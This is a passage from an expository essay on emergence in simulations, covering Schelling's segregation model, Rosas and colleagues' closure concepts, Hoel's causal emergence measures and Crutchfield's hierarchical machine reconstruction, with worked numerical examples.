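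The same start gives very different results if the agents want a different share of like neighbours.

| Share each agent wants | Moves | Average share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one third | 2 | 45% |
| At least one half | 7 | 80% |
| At least three quarters | 0 | 36% |

With the highest threshold, every agent is discontented but none moves, because each empty cell has two black and two white neighbours, and so no agent can find a place where more than half the neighbours match it. We can prove this from the starting board without running the model, whereas the figure of 80 per cent came from making the moves one at a time.

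Now suppose we keep the threshold at one half but work backwards, checking the cells from the bottom right corner and choosing the last suitable gap. The starting board looks the same upside down, so the result is the earlier one turned upside down. The black agents end up on the left and the white ones on the right, and the average is again 80 per cent. Someone who didn't know the order of the moves could not have predicted the colour of a given cell, but could have predicted the degree of segregation in both runs.

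A researcher would use a much larger board, fill it at random perhaps a thousand times for each threshold, and record the average share at the end of each run. These records show how strongly such boards usually segregate at each threshold and how much the results vary, but not which colour will occupy a particular cell. The rule treats both colours alike, and when there are equal numbers of each, any random starting board is as likely as the same board with the colours swapped. Each cell therefore ends up black exactly as often as white over all possible starts. A forecaster needs some knowledge of the particular starting board to do better than even odds.

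The small run explains how a wish for at least half can lead to 80 per cent. A move that makes one agent content may give its new neighbours of the other colour a reason to leave. A segregated town therefore does not prove that its residents want segregation. But the run doesn't explain why any real city is segregated. Laws, house prices or landlords who turn people away could produce the same map, and the model contains none of them. The list of seven moves is also a poor explanation by itself. Bedau warns that derivations by simulation are full of accidental detail, which can hide a simpler explanation at the higher level.

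### Accounts that include an observer

A program like this one produces a long list of detailed states, and someone has to recognise a cluster in them. Bedau leaves this observer out of his definition, but Rasmussen and Barrett (1995) include one in theirs, in *Elements of a Theory of Simulation*. They begin with objects S¹ᵢ and an observation function O¹, which gives the properties an observer can detect in each object. As the objects interact they produce a larger structure S², to which the observer may apply a second function, O². A property P is emergent if and only if the observer can detect it in the structure but not in the objects, that is, P ∈ O²(S²) but P ∉ O¹(S¹ᵢ). On Schelling's board, O¹ could give one agent's colour and position, and O² the average share of like neighbours. In Rasmussen and Barrett's example, vehicles interact to produce a traffic jam, whose lifetime is not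 a property of any vehicle.

This definition is much broader than Bedau's. The traffic jam restricts the vehicles in it, but Rasmussen and Barrett do not require a whole to affect its parts. They count the joint distribution of heads and tails from two independent coins as emergent, although it has no influence on the coins and anyone can work it out without a simulation. They also describe this stage of an investigation as "essentially representational" and not inherently explanatory.

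In *On Complexity and Emergence*, Standish replaces the two observation functions with two languages. The micro-language describes the parts and the macro-language describes the whole. A phenomenon is emergent if it is a basic concept of the macro-language and can't be described with the basic concepts of the micro-language. The micro-language of the Game of Life has only cells, their states and their neighbourhoods. It can describe a particular pattern of five live cells, but Standish argues that it can't express that two such patterns, one cell apart diagonally, are the same glider at different times. Whether this is true depends on what the micro-language includes. If it lets us group states together, the coarse-graining that gives the glider's four shapes one position already defines the glider in terms of cells.

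Emergence in this sense is relative to a pair of descriptions, but Standish denies that this makes it subjective. His example is entropy. Two physicists who choose the same microscopic and macroscopic descriptions of a gas will agree on its entropy.

The observer's reactions matter most in the test that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. It has three conditions:

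- Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in a language L₁.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a language L₂.
- Surprise: the two languages differ, and the observer can't easily see how the interactions in L₁ cause the behaviour in L₂.

Langton's ant passes the test. This simulated ant walks on a grid of black and white cells. It switches the colour of each cell it lands on, turning right if the cell was white and left if it was black. After a long disordered period it begins to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends forever in one direction. A robot that follows walls because it seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails the test, since an observer who knows these two behaviours can easily work out that it will follow walls.

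Ronald and colleagues concede that simulated flocking passed their test in 1987 but arguably no longer does, because computer animators now use it routinely. Standish objects that surprise disappears once an observer recognises the emergent property, whereas his definition still applies. The program hasn't changed since 1987, so if emergence is a fact about the program, the test measures something else. The test is more useful for recording how well designers understand their designs. Ronald and Sipper (2001) use it this way in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, for neural networks that classify patterns and robots with evolved behaviour. They imagine an evolved robot that clears 72 per cent of the litter in an office, although its designer can't fully explain how. They conclude that such products need much stricter testing than conventional ones, because no well-understood theory establishes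 the limits within which they work.

Cooper (2011), in *Definability in the Real Universe*, emphasizes the gap between the languages. Adding one quantifier, a phrase such as "there is a step at which", to the language of observation can turn a computable question into an undecidable one. For example, whether a program has halted by step n is computable, but whether there is a step at which it has halted is the halting problem, which is undecidable.

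### Objections and replies

Bedau's definition may be too broad. A bread knife's ability to slice a loaf could be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules, and so could countless arbitrary macrostates of the Game of Life. Bedau accepts this consequence. He holds that weak emergence is the rule in complex systems and that the scientist's task is to find the interesting cases.

Random macrostates are harder to accept as emergent. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain points out that a macrostate with no pattern counts as weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. She therefore also requires the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list. For example, a 12-by-12 grid with 28 black cells takes 144 bits to list cell by cell, but only about 107 bits with a code that gives the number of black cells and then identifies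 which of the possible arrangements of that many black cells it is.

If a rule, a starting pattern and a number of steps count as a description of a later state, the condition excludes only disorder that was already in the starting state. In the Game of Life, for example, the rule, a short starting pattern and the number of steps together form a short description of any later state, however disordered it looks. Huneman instead uses filters, developed by James Crutchfield and others, that pick out regular regions in a cellular automaton and the boundaries that move between them like particles. If a filter reveals no such structure, he can set the process aside as random. He admits that this may not exclude every random case.

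Joshua Epstein, who builds models of societies out of simulated agents, argues that because the agents' rules generate everything in such a model, either everything in it is emergent or nothing is. Huneman replies that Epstein confuses two meanings of "deduce". We can deduce every outcome by simulating the agents, but we can deduce only some outcomes by a shortcut that goes directly from one state of the whole system to a later one. The blinking row has such a shortcut. Huneman reserves "emergent" for processes that lack one, so the word applies to some outcomes and not to others.

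This reply depends on knowing which processes lack a short cut, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Bedau says that he knows of no proof that the R-pentomino's behaviour is underivable without simulation, and he relies on the fact that nobody has found another way. That is reasonable, but someone might still find one. A person who watched a glider without noticing its four-step cycle might also have thought that only simulation could locate it after 4,000 steps. The theorem that Huneman cites does not rule out a short cut, because mathematicians have not proved that PSPACE-complete problems lack polynomial-time solutions, although most believe it. In a footnote he treats it as settled that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, but that is also unproved. Ghomi, in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), goes further and argues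 that even computational irreducibility, the lack of any quicker way to compute an outcome, cannot support a theory of emergence.

Simulation is also hard to separate from other kinds of derivation. To show that the R-pentomino has stopped growing after 1,103 steps, we have to supplement the simulation with a short argument that the objects left on the grid will stay still, blink or fly away without hitting anything. This derivation is part simulation and part proof, though no one knows how to reach the proof without the simulation.

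Some philosophers doubt that Bedau's definition reveals what emergence is. Berenstain reports Jessica Wilson's objection that a macrostate can meet Bedau's condition and still be nothing over and above the microstates, so weak emergence would concern what we know rather than what exists. John Symons argues that computational models can plausibly explain particular cases of emergence but don't help answer the general metaphysical questions. In a passage Berenstain quotes, Symons adds that conclusions about nature drawn from cellular automata rest on an analogy, and that people usually judge such models by how well they imitate known behaviour. Cariani denies that the programs themselves produce new observables, and thinks the interesting emergence lies in how simulations change people's thinking.

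These doubts weaken any claim that simulation settles what emergence is. They are less of a problem for the claim that simulation can represent emergence, which requires only that some run contain a counterpart of the behaviour. Symons's point about analogy matters more for prediction, because a model that imitates known cases may still fail on a new one.

A run also shows only what its rules generate. Schelling's agents have no money, so no number of runs will show rents rising in a popular district. A researcher learns only about the results that someone measures. The average share of like neighbours was 80 per cent whether the black agents finished on the left or on the right, so anyone who saved only that number would not know that the two boards differed. A run can also end too early to show a pattern that its rules would generate. Langton's ant begins its highway after roughly 10,000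 moves, so an observer who stopped at 5,000 would see only a disordered patch of black and white cells.

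## The view that emergence is a higher-level model that predicts on its own

We can forecast a lone glider's later row and column from its current row and column, without updating any cells. Some researchers think a pattern is emergent if a macro-model like this can predict it on its own, so that we no longer need to run the detailed rules. On this view, emergence makes prediction easier. Bedau, by contrast, calls a pattern emergent if we can derive it only by running those rules.

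### Two routes to the same later state

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, turn this idea into a definition. They compare two theories of the same system, each with its own state space and rule of change, and a map Φ that takes each detailed state to a higher-level one. The higher-level theory emerges from the detailed one if, as with the glider's macro-model, applying Φ and then the higher-level rule gives the same result as applying the detailed rule and then Φ. They leave surprise and novelty out of the definition because they consider them matters of individual judgement.

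The match may be approximate, and it may hold only for a certain set of states, which Carroll and Parola call the domain of applicability. For the glider, these are the grids where nothing is in its path. But Φ has to stay the same over time, because someone who could change it at every step could make any two theories agree.

This bare condition is Type 0 in their classification. Their example is classical mechanics, which emerges from quantum mechanics when particles are heavy and their wave functions stay narrow. The average positions and momenta then nearly obey Newton's equations, although many different wave functions have the same averages. Type 1 applies to systems with parts and requires each higher-level part to consist of its own local collection of smaller parts. To predict the Earth's path around the Sun, for instance, we need to know how the centres of mass of the Earth and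 the other solar system bodies are moving, but not the state of any particle inside them.

Carroll and Parola consider how long a description the map needs, instead of how surprising the behaviour is. A short formula gives the pressure of a gas from the energies of its particles, and the result seems natural. Other maps have no formula, so someone has to list which detailed states belong to which higher-level state. They think behaviour tends to seem surprising when the map needs such a list, and give gliders as an example. But the list for gliders is short, because a glider has only four shapes for each of the four directions it can travel in.

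In Type 2, the higher-level theory includes things that depend on parts scattered across the whole system. A treaty can affect how governments behave, for example, but no particular group of particles is the treaty. The detailed state still determines everything in Types 0 to 2, so Carroll and Parola count all three as weak emergence. Their sense of the term is looser than Bedau's because some of these higher-level theories need no simulation. In Type 3, which is close to strong emergence, the higher-level theory contains something that the detailed theory lacks, and one detailed state may correspond to several higher-level states.

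An observer could easily mistake Type 2 emergence for strong emergence. Carroll and Parola point out that if electrons behaved differently in a brain than in a particle accelerator, an ordinary rule of change could explain the difference, even though it might look like a new power of the whole brain. The rule would need an extra term that is zero when a few particles interact and nonzero when atoms are arranged as they are in a brain. Physicists' current theory of electrons would then be incomplete, and the complete theory would let them deduce what happens in the brain. Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to expect such a term.

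They also stress that macro-models rarely work, because discarding information about the detailed state generally makes accurate prediction impossible. They do not address when a working macro-model exists.

### Grouping states exactly

A three-state Markov chain is enough to show what is required for a higher-level model to predict on its own. In a Markov chain, the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one.

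| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Now we treat A and B as a single state, AB. The chance of staying in AB is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from A and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 from B, so the chance of leaving for C is 0.3 either way. Knowing whether the system is in A or B therefore doesn't improve a forecast of whether it will be in AB or C at the next step. From C, the system enters AB with probability 0.4 and stays in C with probability 0.6. The resulting two-state macro-model remains exact over longer periods. For example, if the system starts in A, the macro-model's probability of being in C two steps later is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39, and the three-state model gives the same figure.

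Suppose we raise B's chance of moving to C from 0.3 to 0.5, and lower its chance of staying in B from 0.6 to 0.4. The chance of leaving AB is now 0.3 from A and 0.5 from B. No single number is right for both, so grouping A and B no longer gives an exact macro-model. Mathematicians call a chain lumpable if a grouping like AB gives an exact macro-model whatever state the system starts in.

A chain may have more than one exact macro-model. In both versions of this chain, we could group A with C instead, since each moves to B with probability 0.2. Grouping B with C fails in both versions because B and C move to A with different probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2. An observer can choose among the groupings that work, but the rule of change determines which ones work.

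### Causal states

In that example we knew the states and their probabilities. Someone who studies a natural system may have only a record of measurements, and has to work out which of its features matter. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed a method for this called computational mechanics, which groups whole histories.

Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and its 1s always come in runs of even length. If it has printed an odd number of 1s since the last 0, the next symbol must be a 1. Otherwise the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. If the last ten symbols are all 1s, they don't help us forecast the next one, because we can't tell how long the run had already been going. But every history that contains a 0 belongs to one of two classes, "odd so far" or "even so far", and a forecaster needs to know only the class.

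These classes are causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when every possible future has the same probability after both:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form the ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of the process. It is the smallest model whose predictions are as good as those made from the entire past. The device's ε-machine has two states, though the number of possible histories is unlimited. Crutchfield also proposed a method for moving to a new class of model when the existing class is inadequate.

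According to *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), causal states show what would happen after an intervention only if the record covers the whole system. If the record leaves something out, causal states are still the best predictors available, but they may not identify causes.

### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use ε-machines to define when a higher level runs by itself, and they compare such a level to software. When a computer carries out the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever individual electrons in the transistors are doing. For a detailed process X and a coarse-grained process Z, they build two machines. The ε-machine of Z groups histories of Z by what they imply for Z's future. A second machine also groups histories by what they imply for Z's future, but it uses histories of X, so it has access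 to details that Z omits. With these they define three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure: the history of X gives no better forecast of Z than Z's own history does. In symbols, I(Z past; Z future) = I(X past; Z future), where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- Causal closure: the states of the two machines match one to one, so every difference in X that matters to Z's future is visible in Z.
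- Computational closure: the ε-machine of Z is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X, so each causal state of X belongs to just one causal state of Z.

Informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z groups present states, as AB does, they also imply computational closure. The altered three-state chain shows that computational closure does not imply the other two. In the long run, a system in AB is equally likely to be in A or B, however long it has been there. An observer who sees only AB and C will therefore find that the system leaves AB with probability 0.4, the average of 0.3 from A and 0.5 from B, and watching for longer will not improve this forecast. The observer's ε-machine has two states, and each of A, B and C belongs to just one of them, so the grouping is computationally closed. It isn't informationally closed, because someone who can tell A from B makes better forecasts.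 The figure of 0.4 also depends on how the system starts. If we know that it begins in A, the probability that it leaves AB at the first step is 0.3.

Most of Rosas and colleagues' case studies are textbook models with known rules, so they could prove closure instead of measuring it. One is the Ehrenfest model, which describes gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule switches chambers with a fixed probability q. Forty molecules have 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.1 trillion, but the number in the left chamber has only 41 possible values. If that number is 30 and q is 1, it falls to 29 with probability 30/40 and rises to 31 with probability 10/40, no matter which molecules are in the left chamber. The macro-model with 41 states therefore gives exactly the same probabilities for this number as the full model, although it can't predict the path the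 number will take.

The same reasoning applies to some models of people. In a model of refugee movements, agents travel between locations with probabilities that depend on the places and the routes between them. Under certain conditions, the number of agents at each location is enough to forecast the later numbers. A relief agency forecasting how full a camp will be can then simulate only the totals, and the computing time depends mostly on the number of locations and very little on the number of refugees. Counts are enough here because agents in the same place are interchangeable, unlike live cells in the Game of Life, whose relative positions matter.

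Some closed quantities can be predicted any number of steps ahead. In the cellular automaton known as rule 150, the cells form a ring, and a cell will be live at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are live now. Each live cell therefore counts towards the next state of three cells, and because three is odd, the total number of live cells always stays odd or always stays even. We can tell from the starting state whether the total will be odd after a million steps, without knowing which cells will be live.

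Another example is the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each of many small magnets points up or down. Rosas and colleagues show that its total energy is closed, but they assume that swapping any magnets leaves the energy unchanged. Their result therefore doesn't cover the usual version of the model, in which each magnet interacts only with its neighbours and a swap can change the energy.

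Their example from neural networks is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Its neurons are on or off, and the designer sets the connections from a list of patterns so that the network tends to settle into one of them. For each pattern, the overlap, a number between −1 and 1, measures how well the current activity matches it. The input to every neuron depends only on these overlaps, so the overlaps form a closed level. A network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns therefore has a macro-model with five variables. The designer knows the patterns and so knows which coarse-graining to try, but someone studying a network that learned its connections from data has no such list.

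A process can be informationally closed and still be unpredictable. If one part of a system is pure noise, like a series of coin tosses, it is closed because nothing else in the system helps to forecast it, but its own past doesn't help either. The ε-machine for such a process has a single state, so Rosas and colleagues classify this level as computationally trivial.

Real macro-models are seldom perfectly closed, so it is useful to measure how far one falls short. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, had earlier defined an emergent process Y as one whose future the detailed process X does not help to predict once we know Y's own past. They measure any departure from this by

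T = H(Y now | Y past) − H(Y now | Y past, X past),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. If T is zero, Y is dynamically independent of X. For AB in the original three-state chain, T is zero. In the altered chain, its long-run value is 0.971 − 0.956 = 0.015 bits per step, so an observer who ignores the difference between A and B loses very little.

Barnett and Seth give a galaxy as an example. The current average position and total momentum of its stars perfectly predict the future values of both, without the details of any star. An arbitrary grouping of the galaxy's states will almost certainly fail the test, so Barnett and Seth treat finding the right coarse-graining as a problem in itself. For linear systems with noise, they search by computer for coarse-grainings with the lowest T.

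### Effective information

An informationally closed macro-model forecasts its own variables as well as the detailed model would. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and claims that a macro-model can explain causes better than the detailed one. He measures causes by intervention, because observation alone can mislead. *A primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which may predict air conditioner sales in July, although changing the first would not change the second.

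*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a measure called effective information. An experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information is the uncertainty about the next state when we don't know which state the experimenter chose, minus the average uncertainty when we do.

Hoel's example is a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random, each with probability 1/3, and once in state 4 it stays there. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Setting state 4 leaves no uncertainty about the next state, while setting any other state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

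If we group states 1, 2 and 3, we get a macro-model with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If we set each one half the time, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state before we know which was set and none afterwards, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence and compares it to an error-correcting code. If we used the four states to send four different messages, the wrong one would often arrive, whereas with only the two groups we could send fewer messages but every one would arrive correctly.

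Causal emergence doesn't require chance. A network of six AND gates, which switch on only if both their inputs are on, is deterministic, but many of its states lead to the same next state. Grouping the states raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. Grouping can't raise effective information if each state leads to a different next state. In Heylighen's terms, such a process conserves all distinctions, as classical mechanics does. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics is like this at the most detailed level.

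### The choice of interventions

Critics object that the gain depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. The four-state example supports them, because its whole gain comes from a change in these frequencies. The experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time in the detailed model but half the time in the macro-model. The detailed model also gives 1 bit if we use the macro-model's frequencies, setting state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The macro-model gives 0.81 bits if we use the detailed model's frequencies.

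Hoel accepts that choosing a macro-model changes the distribution of interventions, and thinks this is why causal emergence works. Engineers similarly define the capacity of a communication channel as the most information it can carry under the best choice of inputs. He adds that nature may supply its own distribution, if a system's surroundings act on it more often in some ways than in others. This is a fair defence of macro-models as guides to where to intervene. It also implies that the detailed system could carry the full 1 bit if someone chose the interventions well.

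Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make a different objection in *Causal Emergence*, that interventions on Hoel's macro-variables are ambiguous. In the altered three-state chain, an experimenter told to set the system to AB could choose A, after which the system leaves with probability 0.3, or B, after which it leaves with probability 0.5. Hoel averages over the two, but a single experiment has to use one of them. Eberhardt and Lee also show that the order in which one leaves out variables and groups states can change the result.

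The computer scientist Scott Aaronson states the claim more strongly in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, as the view that large-scale systems can contain information that is relevant to predicting their future and not reducible to information about their parts. The four-state example does not support this version, because anyone who knows that the system is in state 2 also knows that it is in the group, and can make every forecast that the macro-model makes. Hoel himself separates prediction from causation. In principle, the positions and speeds of all the particles in a room could be used to predict what its thermostat will read, but he argues that the temperature causes the reading, since many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same one.

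### Changes to the measures in 2025 and 2026

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) has since replaced effective information with a score for each level that adds determinism and specificity, then subtracts 1. Determinism is how narrowly the present state limits the next one, and specificity is how little the effects of different states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. In the four-state example, with the states at each level equally frequent, the score rises from 0.41 for the detailed model to 1 for the macro-model.

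Hoel argues that gains on the new score no longer depend on the choice of interventions, and he is right in the four-state example. If the experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time at both levels, the score still rises, from 0.41 to 0.81. But it rises because the macro-model has fewer possible next states and so leaves less undecided, which weakens the claim. Both levels carry the same 0.81 bits about the next state. That is 41 per cent of the 2 bits a four-state model could carry, and 81 per cent of the 1 bit a two-state model could carry.

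The new score also detects cases that effective information misses. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its own block. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so it shows no gain, while the new score rises from one third to 1. For support, Hoel also cites *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which he co-wrote. The paper tested a dozen measures from different fields and found causal emergence with all of them, though effective information was the most conservative.

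The older theory picked out one best level. The 2025 version follows a path of coarser and coarser groupings and measures the gain each step adds. Hoel calls a system more complex if the gains are spread over many steps. He compares two eight-state systems that are as alike as possible, except that one has structure at intermediate levels. The system with that structure scores 2.07 bits for the spread of its gains, and the other scores 1.67.

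Hoel criticises closure tests because they show which macro-models are valid summaries but do not measure what each one adds to the detailed model. He is right that a valid summary may add nothing about causes. But closure is more useful to forecasters, because it shows when they can safely ignore the details.

The amount of computation is a problem for all these methods, because four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140 and twenty in about 52 trillion. Researchers have therefore used singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, to estimate the available gain from the table of transition probabilities without trying every grouping. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) applies this approach to systems with Gaussian noise, and *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) covers estimation for larger systems. Other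 researchers train neural networks to detect causal emergence in data. These networks are tools for studying other systems, unlike the Hopfield network, which was itself the system under study.

These measures can reveal patterns in real data. *Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's earlier measure to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions in all. They generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. They were comparing networks that biologists had already mapped, and the comparison doesn't predict how any of those networks will change.

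### What the methods need in advance

To test a grouping, a researcher needs either the system's rule or a record of its behaviour. With the rule, the researcher can prove that a macro-model works before anyone has run the system, as with the Ehrenfest model. Without it, the researcher has to observe the system first. Rosas and colleagues' theory also assumes that the statistics stay the same over time. If the device that prints even runs of 1s suddenly printed a 2, an ε-machine built from its earlier output would have given that symbol zero probability. Rosas and colleagues also say that estimating large ε-machines from real data is still difficult.

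Hoel's original theory also requires the researcher to have a strategy for coarse-graining, or grouping states, beforehand, as the 2025 review notes. A computer can search through many groupings, but each one groups states that the detailed model already contains. The search can't produce a variable whose value those states don't determine, such as a use for an engine block that no one has thought of, so Longo and colleagues' objection about uses still applies.

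Even an exact macro-model does not show when the system is about to leave the conditions under which the model applies. For example, someone who forecasts a glider's position has to check the rest of the grid to find out whether the forecast will hold.

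## Whether a model that changes its own state space is still a fixed model

When a glider breaks up, an observer who was tracking its row and column needs a different model. Heylighen held that no fixed model can describe this kind of replacement. An obvious objection is that programmers routinely write single programs whose objects appear, merge, split and disappear.

### One program with a growing list

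Such a program stores its objects in a list that can grow and shrink. Suppose each entry contains the shape of one rigid body and six numbers for its position and orientation. When Heylighen's two magnets snap together, the program deletes their entries and adds one for the pair. When his glass breaks, the program deletes the glass's entry and adds one for each piece.

| Event | Entries in the list | Numbers that can vary |
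|---|---|---|
| Start | Magnet A, magnet B, glass | 18 |
| The magnets join | Pair AB, glass | 12 |
| The glass breaks into three | Pair AB, three pieces | 24 |

The code stays the same during this run. Let Xₙ be the set of all possible arrangements of n bodies. The program's state space is the union X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ …, which contains lists of every length. The run begins in X₃, moves to X₂ and ends in X₄, without leaving the union. The program is therefore a fixed model, and its run contains a counterpart of both events. Unlike a model made of bonded particles, it doesn't have to describe the pieces before the glass breaks. The programmer must supply a rule for when the glass breaks and into what shapes, but every model needs a rule of change.

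Heylighen could answer that a break may also create new properties. A curved piece of glass may focus sunlight and start a fire, and this program has no variable for light or heat. But a programmer can store variables and rules as data too. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, note that code normally stays fixed while a program runs, but that some languages let a program examine and rewrite its own code. In other languages, a programmer can write an interpreter for such a language. Like Turing's universal machine, the interpreter follows the same instructions throughout, and the changing program is part of its data.

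The same construction turns any sufficiently precise metamodel into a fixed model. Suppose a metamodel covers models numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a procedure that produces each model from its number. It also has a rule T for when to switch models and how to carry the state across. If x is a state of model i, we can write the combined state as (i, x), and T takes (i, x) to (j, y), where j may equal i. These pairs form a single state space, and T is a fixed rule on it. Heylighen's metamodel is exempt from this objection only if nobody can state T precisely, in which case nobody can run the metamodel.

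### What the programmer supplied

People who side with Heylighen can reply that the programmer supplied all the possible states and moves in advance. Boschetti and Gray argue in *A Turing test for emergence* that a simulation only transforms the information in its code and input, just as a theorem only transforms the information in the axioms. On this view, any physical law that a program generates must already be implicit in the laws someone coded.

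However, something can be implicit without being known. Boschetti and Gray's own example, Pythagoras' theorem, follows from Euclid's axioms, but nobody learns the theorem just by reading the axioms. They accept that a simulation helps people see consequences of their code that they could not envisage. The difficulty of foreseeing those consequences makes prediction harder, but it doesn't stop the program from representing the behaviour. The reply accounts for where a program's possibilities come from, but it doesn't show that the program lacks them.

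The reply also proves too much, because it applies to nature too. If unchanging physical laws govern everything, every broken glass was implicit in those laws and in earlier states of the world, apart from the effects of chance. Boschetti and Gray address this consequence by saying that new causal laws either are only apparent or arise from natural processes that no algorithm can carry out.

Boschetti and Gray are most interested in cases where control appears at a higher level. For example, we can ask a friend to play music without giving instructions to the friend's cells. They think no algorithm can produce this kind of control. They argue that gliders lack it because we could affect a glider only by rewriting the code of the cellular automaton. But we can also destroy a glider by adding a few live cells in its path, which changes the state of the grid but not the rule.

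### Three kinds of novelty

Banzhaf and colleagues classify new events by how much of a description they force an observer to change. They use the word "meta-model" for the set of concepts from which people build models, which they compare to the key of a map. This is a modelling language, and not a metamodel in Heylighen's sense, because it doesn't describe how one model replaces another. Their classification has three categories:

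- Variation is novelty within the model. A finch's beak gets longer, or a population shrinks.
- Innovation is novelty that changes the model. A new species joins an ecosystem, or a model with variables x and y acquires a third variable, z.
- Emergence is novelty that changes the modelling language. The first many-celled organism appears, for example, and the language has no concept for a level above the single cell.

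By these definitions, Heylighen's broken glass is an innovation rather than a case of emergence, because the pieces are additional rigid bodies, which the language already covers. The magnets could count as either variation or innovation. Banzhaf and colleagues treat the extinction of a species as variation if the modeller keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, and as innovation if the modeller removes it. The observer of the magnets can likewise keep the six numbers that have become constant or drop them.

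This leads to a regress, because a meta-model, which Banzhaf and colleagues call "a model of a model", needs a language of its own, and an event that doesn't fit one language may fit a broader one. They drew their meta-model in UML, a standard notation for software design. In their language, each level of organisation is a separate concept, so the first entity at a new level always counts as emergence and the next as innovation. If they had written "there may be any number of levels" at the start, the first would have been an innovation too. They accept that the result depends on the model. An observer whose model already describes an ecosystem as it will be after a new species has split off will not see the split as a departure from the model.

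The regress limits what either side can claim. Whatever language a model uses, a system may do something that language cannot describe, which supports Heylighen. But each event in these examples can be described in some language, so someone can always write a broader fixed model after the event.

Banzhaf and colleagues also distinguish two models of the same program. An engineering model specifies what the programmer has to build, while a scientific model describes what an observer sees when the program runs. In the Game of Life, the engineering model consists of the grid and Conway's rule. The scientific model starts with cells that switch on and off, which is variation. The observer then adds a level for patterns that hold together, such as blocks and blinking rows, which is emergence. Gliders and their collisions are innovations at that level, and a Turing machine made of such patterns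 requires another level. The scientific model has changed four times while the engineering model has stayed the same. Heylighen's claim is therefore true of the scientific model, and the programmers' objection is true of the engineering model.

A program can take over some of the observer's work. The programmer of a flocking simulation might add a detector that reports a flock when one forms, or code that treats the flock as a single object. In both cases the programmer has to anticipate flocks. It would be harder to build a program that recognised an unanticipated kind of object and wrote its own code to handle it. Banzhaf and colleagues set this as a challenge for their field. Heylighen's sketch of a program left this to a human user.

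### A procedure for changing models

Crutchfield, who developed the ε-machine, asked how an observer can discover anything new when every description uses the language the observer already has. His answer is a procedure called hierarchical machine reconstruction, which Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, describes in terms of an observer with limited memory. It works roughly as follows:

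1. Record a stream of measurements and find the sequences that recur in it.
2. Group the histories into causal states, as for any ε-machine. These become the states of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory.
3. Repeat this with more data. If the number of states stops growing, keep the model.
4. If the number keeps growing, look for a pattern among the states themselves, and use it to build a small model from a richer class.

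One of his examples is a system on the border of chaos, for which the number of states grows without limit. The richer model that replaces the automaton has two registers, A and B, that store strings of 0s and 1s. At each step, the machine adds the contents of B to the end of A, and moves the old contents of A into B. If A starts as 1 and B as 0, then A becomes

1, 10, 101, 10110, 10110101, …

The lengths are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which are Fibonacci numbers, so Crutchfield calls this the Fibonacci machine. If the process continues forever, the sequence never settles into a repeating cycle. It contains n + 1 different blocks of n digits, so there are four different blocks of three digits, for example. As an observer looks at longer blocks, a finite automaton has to keep growing to allow for the new ones, while the machine with two registers stays the same size.

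This procedure does much of what Heylighen wanted from a metamodel. It shows when to abandon a model and how to build the next one from it. *Computational Mechanics*, a web page about the method, adds that in principle someone could program the whole process. Such a program would be a fixed model of a changing observer, with states of the form (i, x).

It differs from Heylighen's metamodel in that the system may stay the same while the observer's model changes. The Fibonacci machine, for instance, follows the same rule throughout. Moving to a richer class of model also adds no new measurements, since the observer still receives only 0s and 1s. By Cariani's test, this is combinatoric novelty. If an animal starts to respond to a smell, a biologist who measures only light and noise will not discover the smell by choosing a more powerful class of model.

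Crutchfield later studied systems in which the machines themselves change. In *Primordial Evolution in the Finitary Process Soup*, Görnerup and Crutchfield (2007) simulate a "soup" of ε-machines that react with one another, as a simple model of evolution before life began. Self-replicating processes evolve in the soup and build successively higher levels of organisation.

### Whether organisms escape computation

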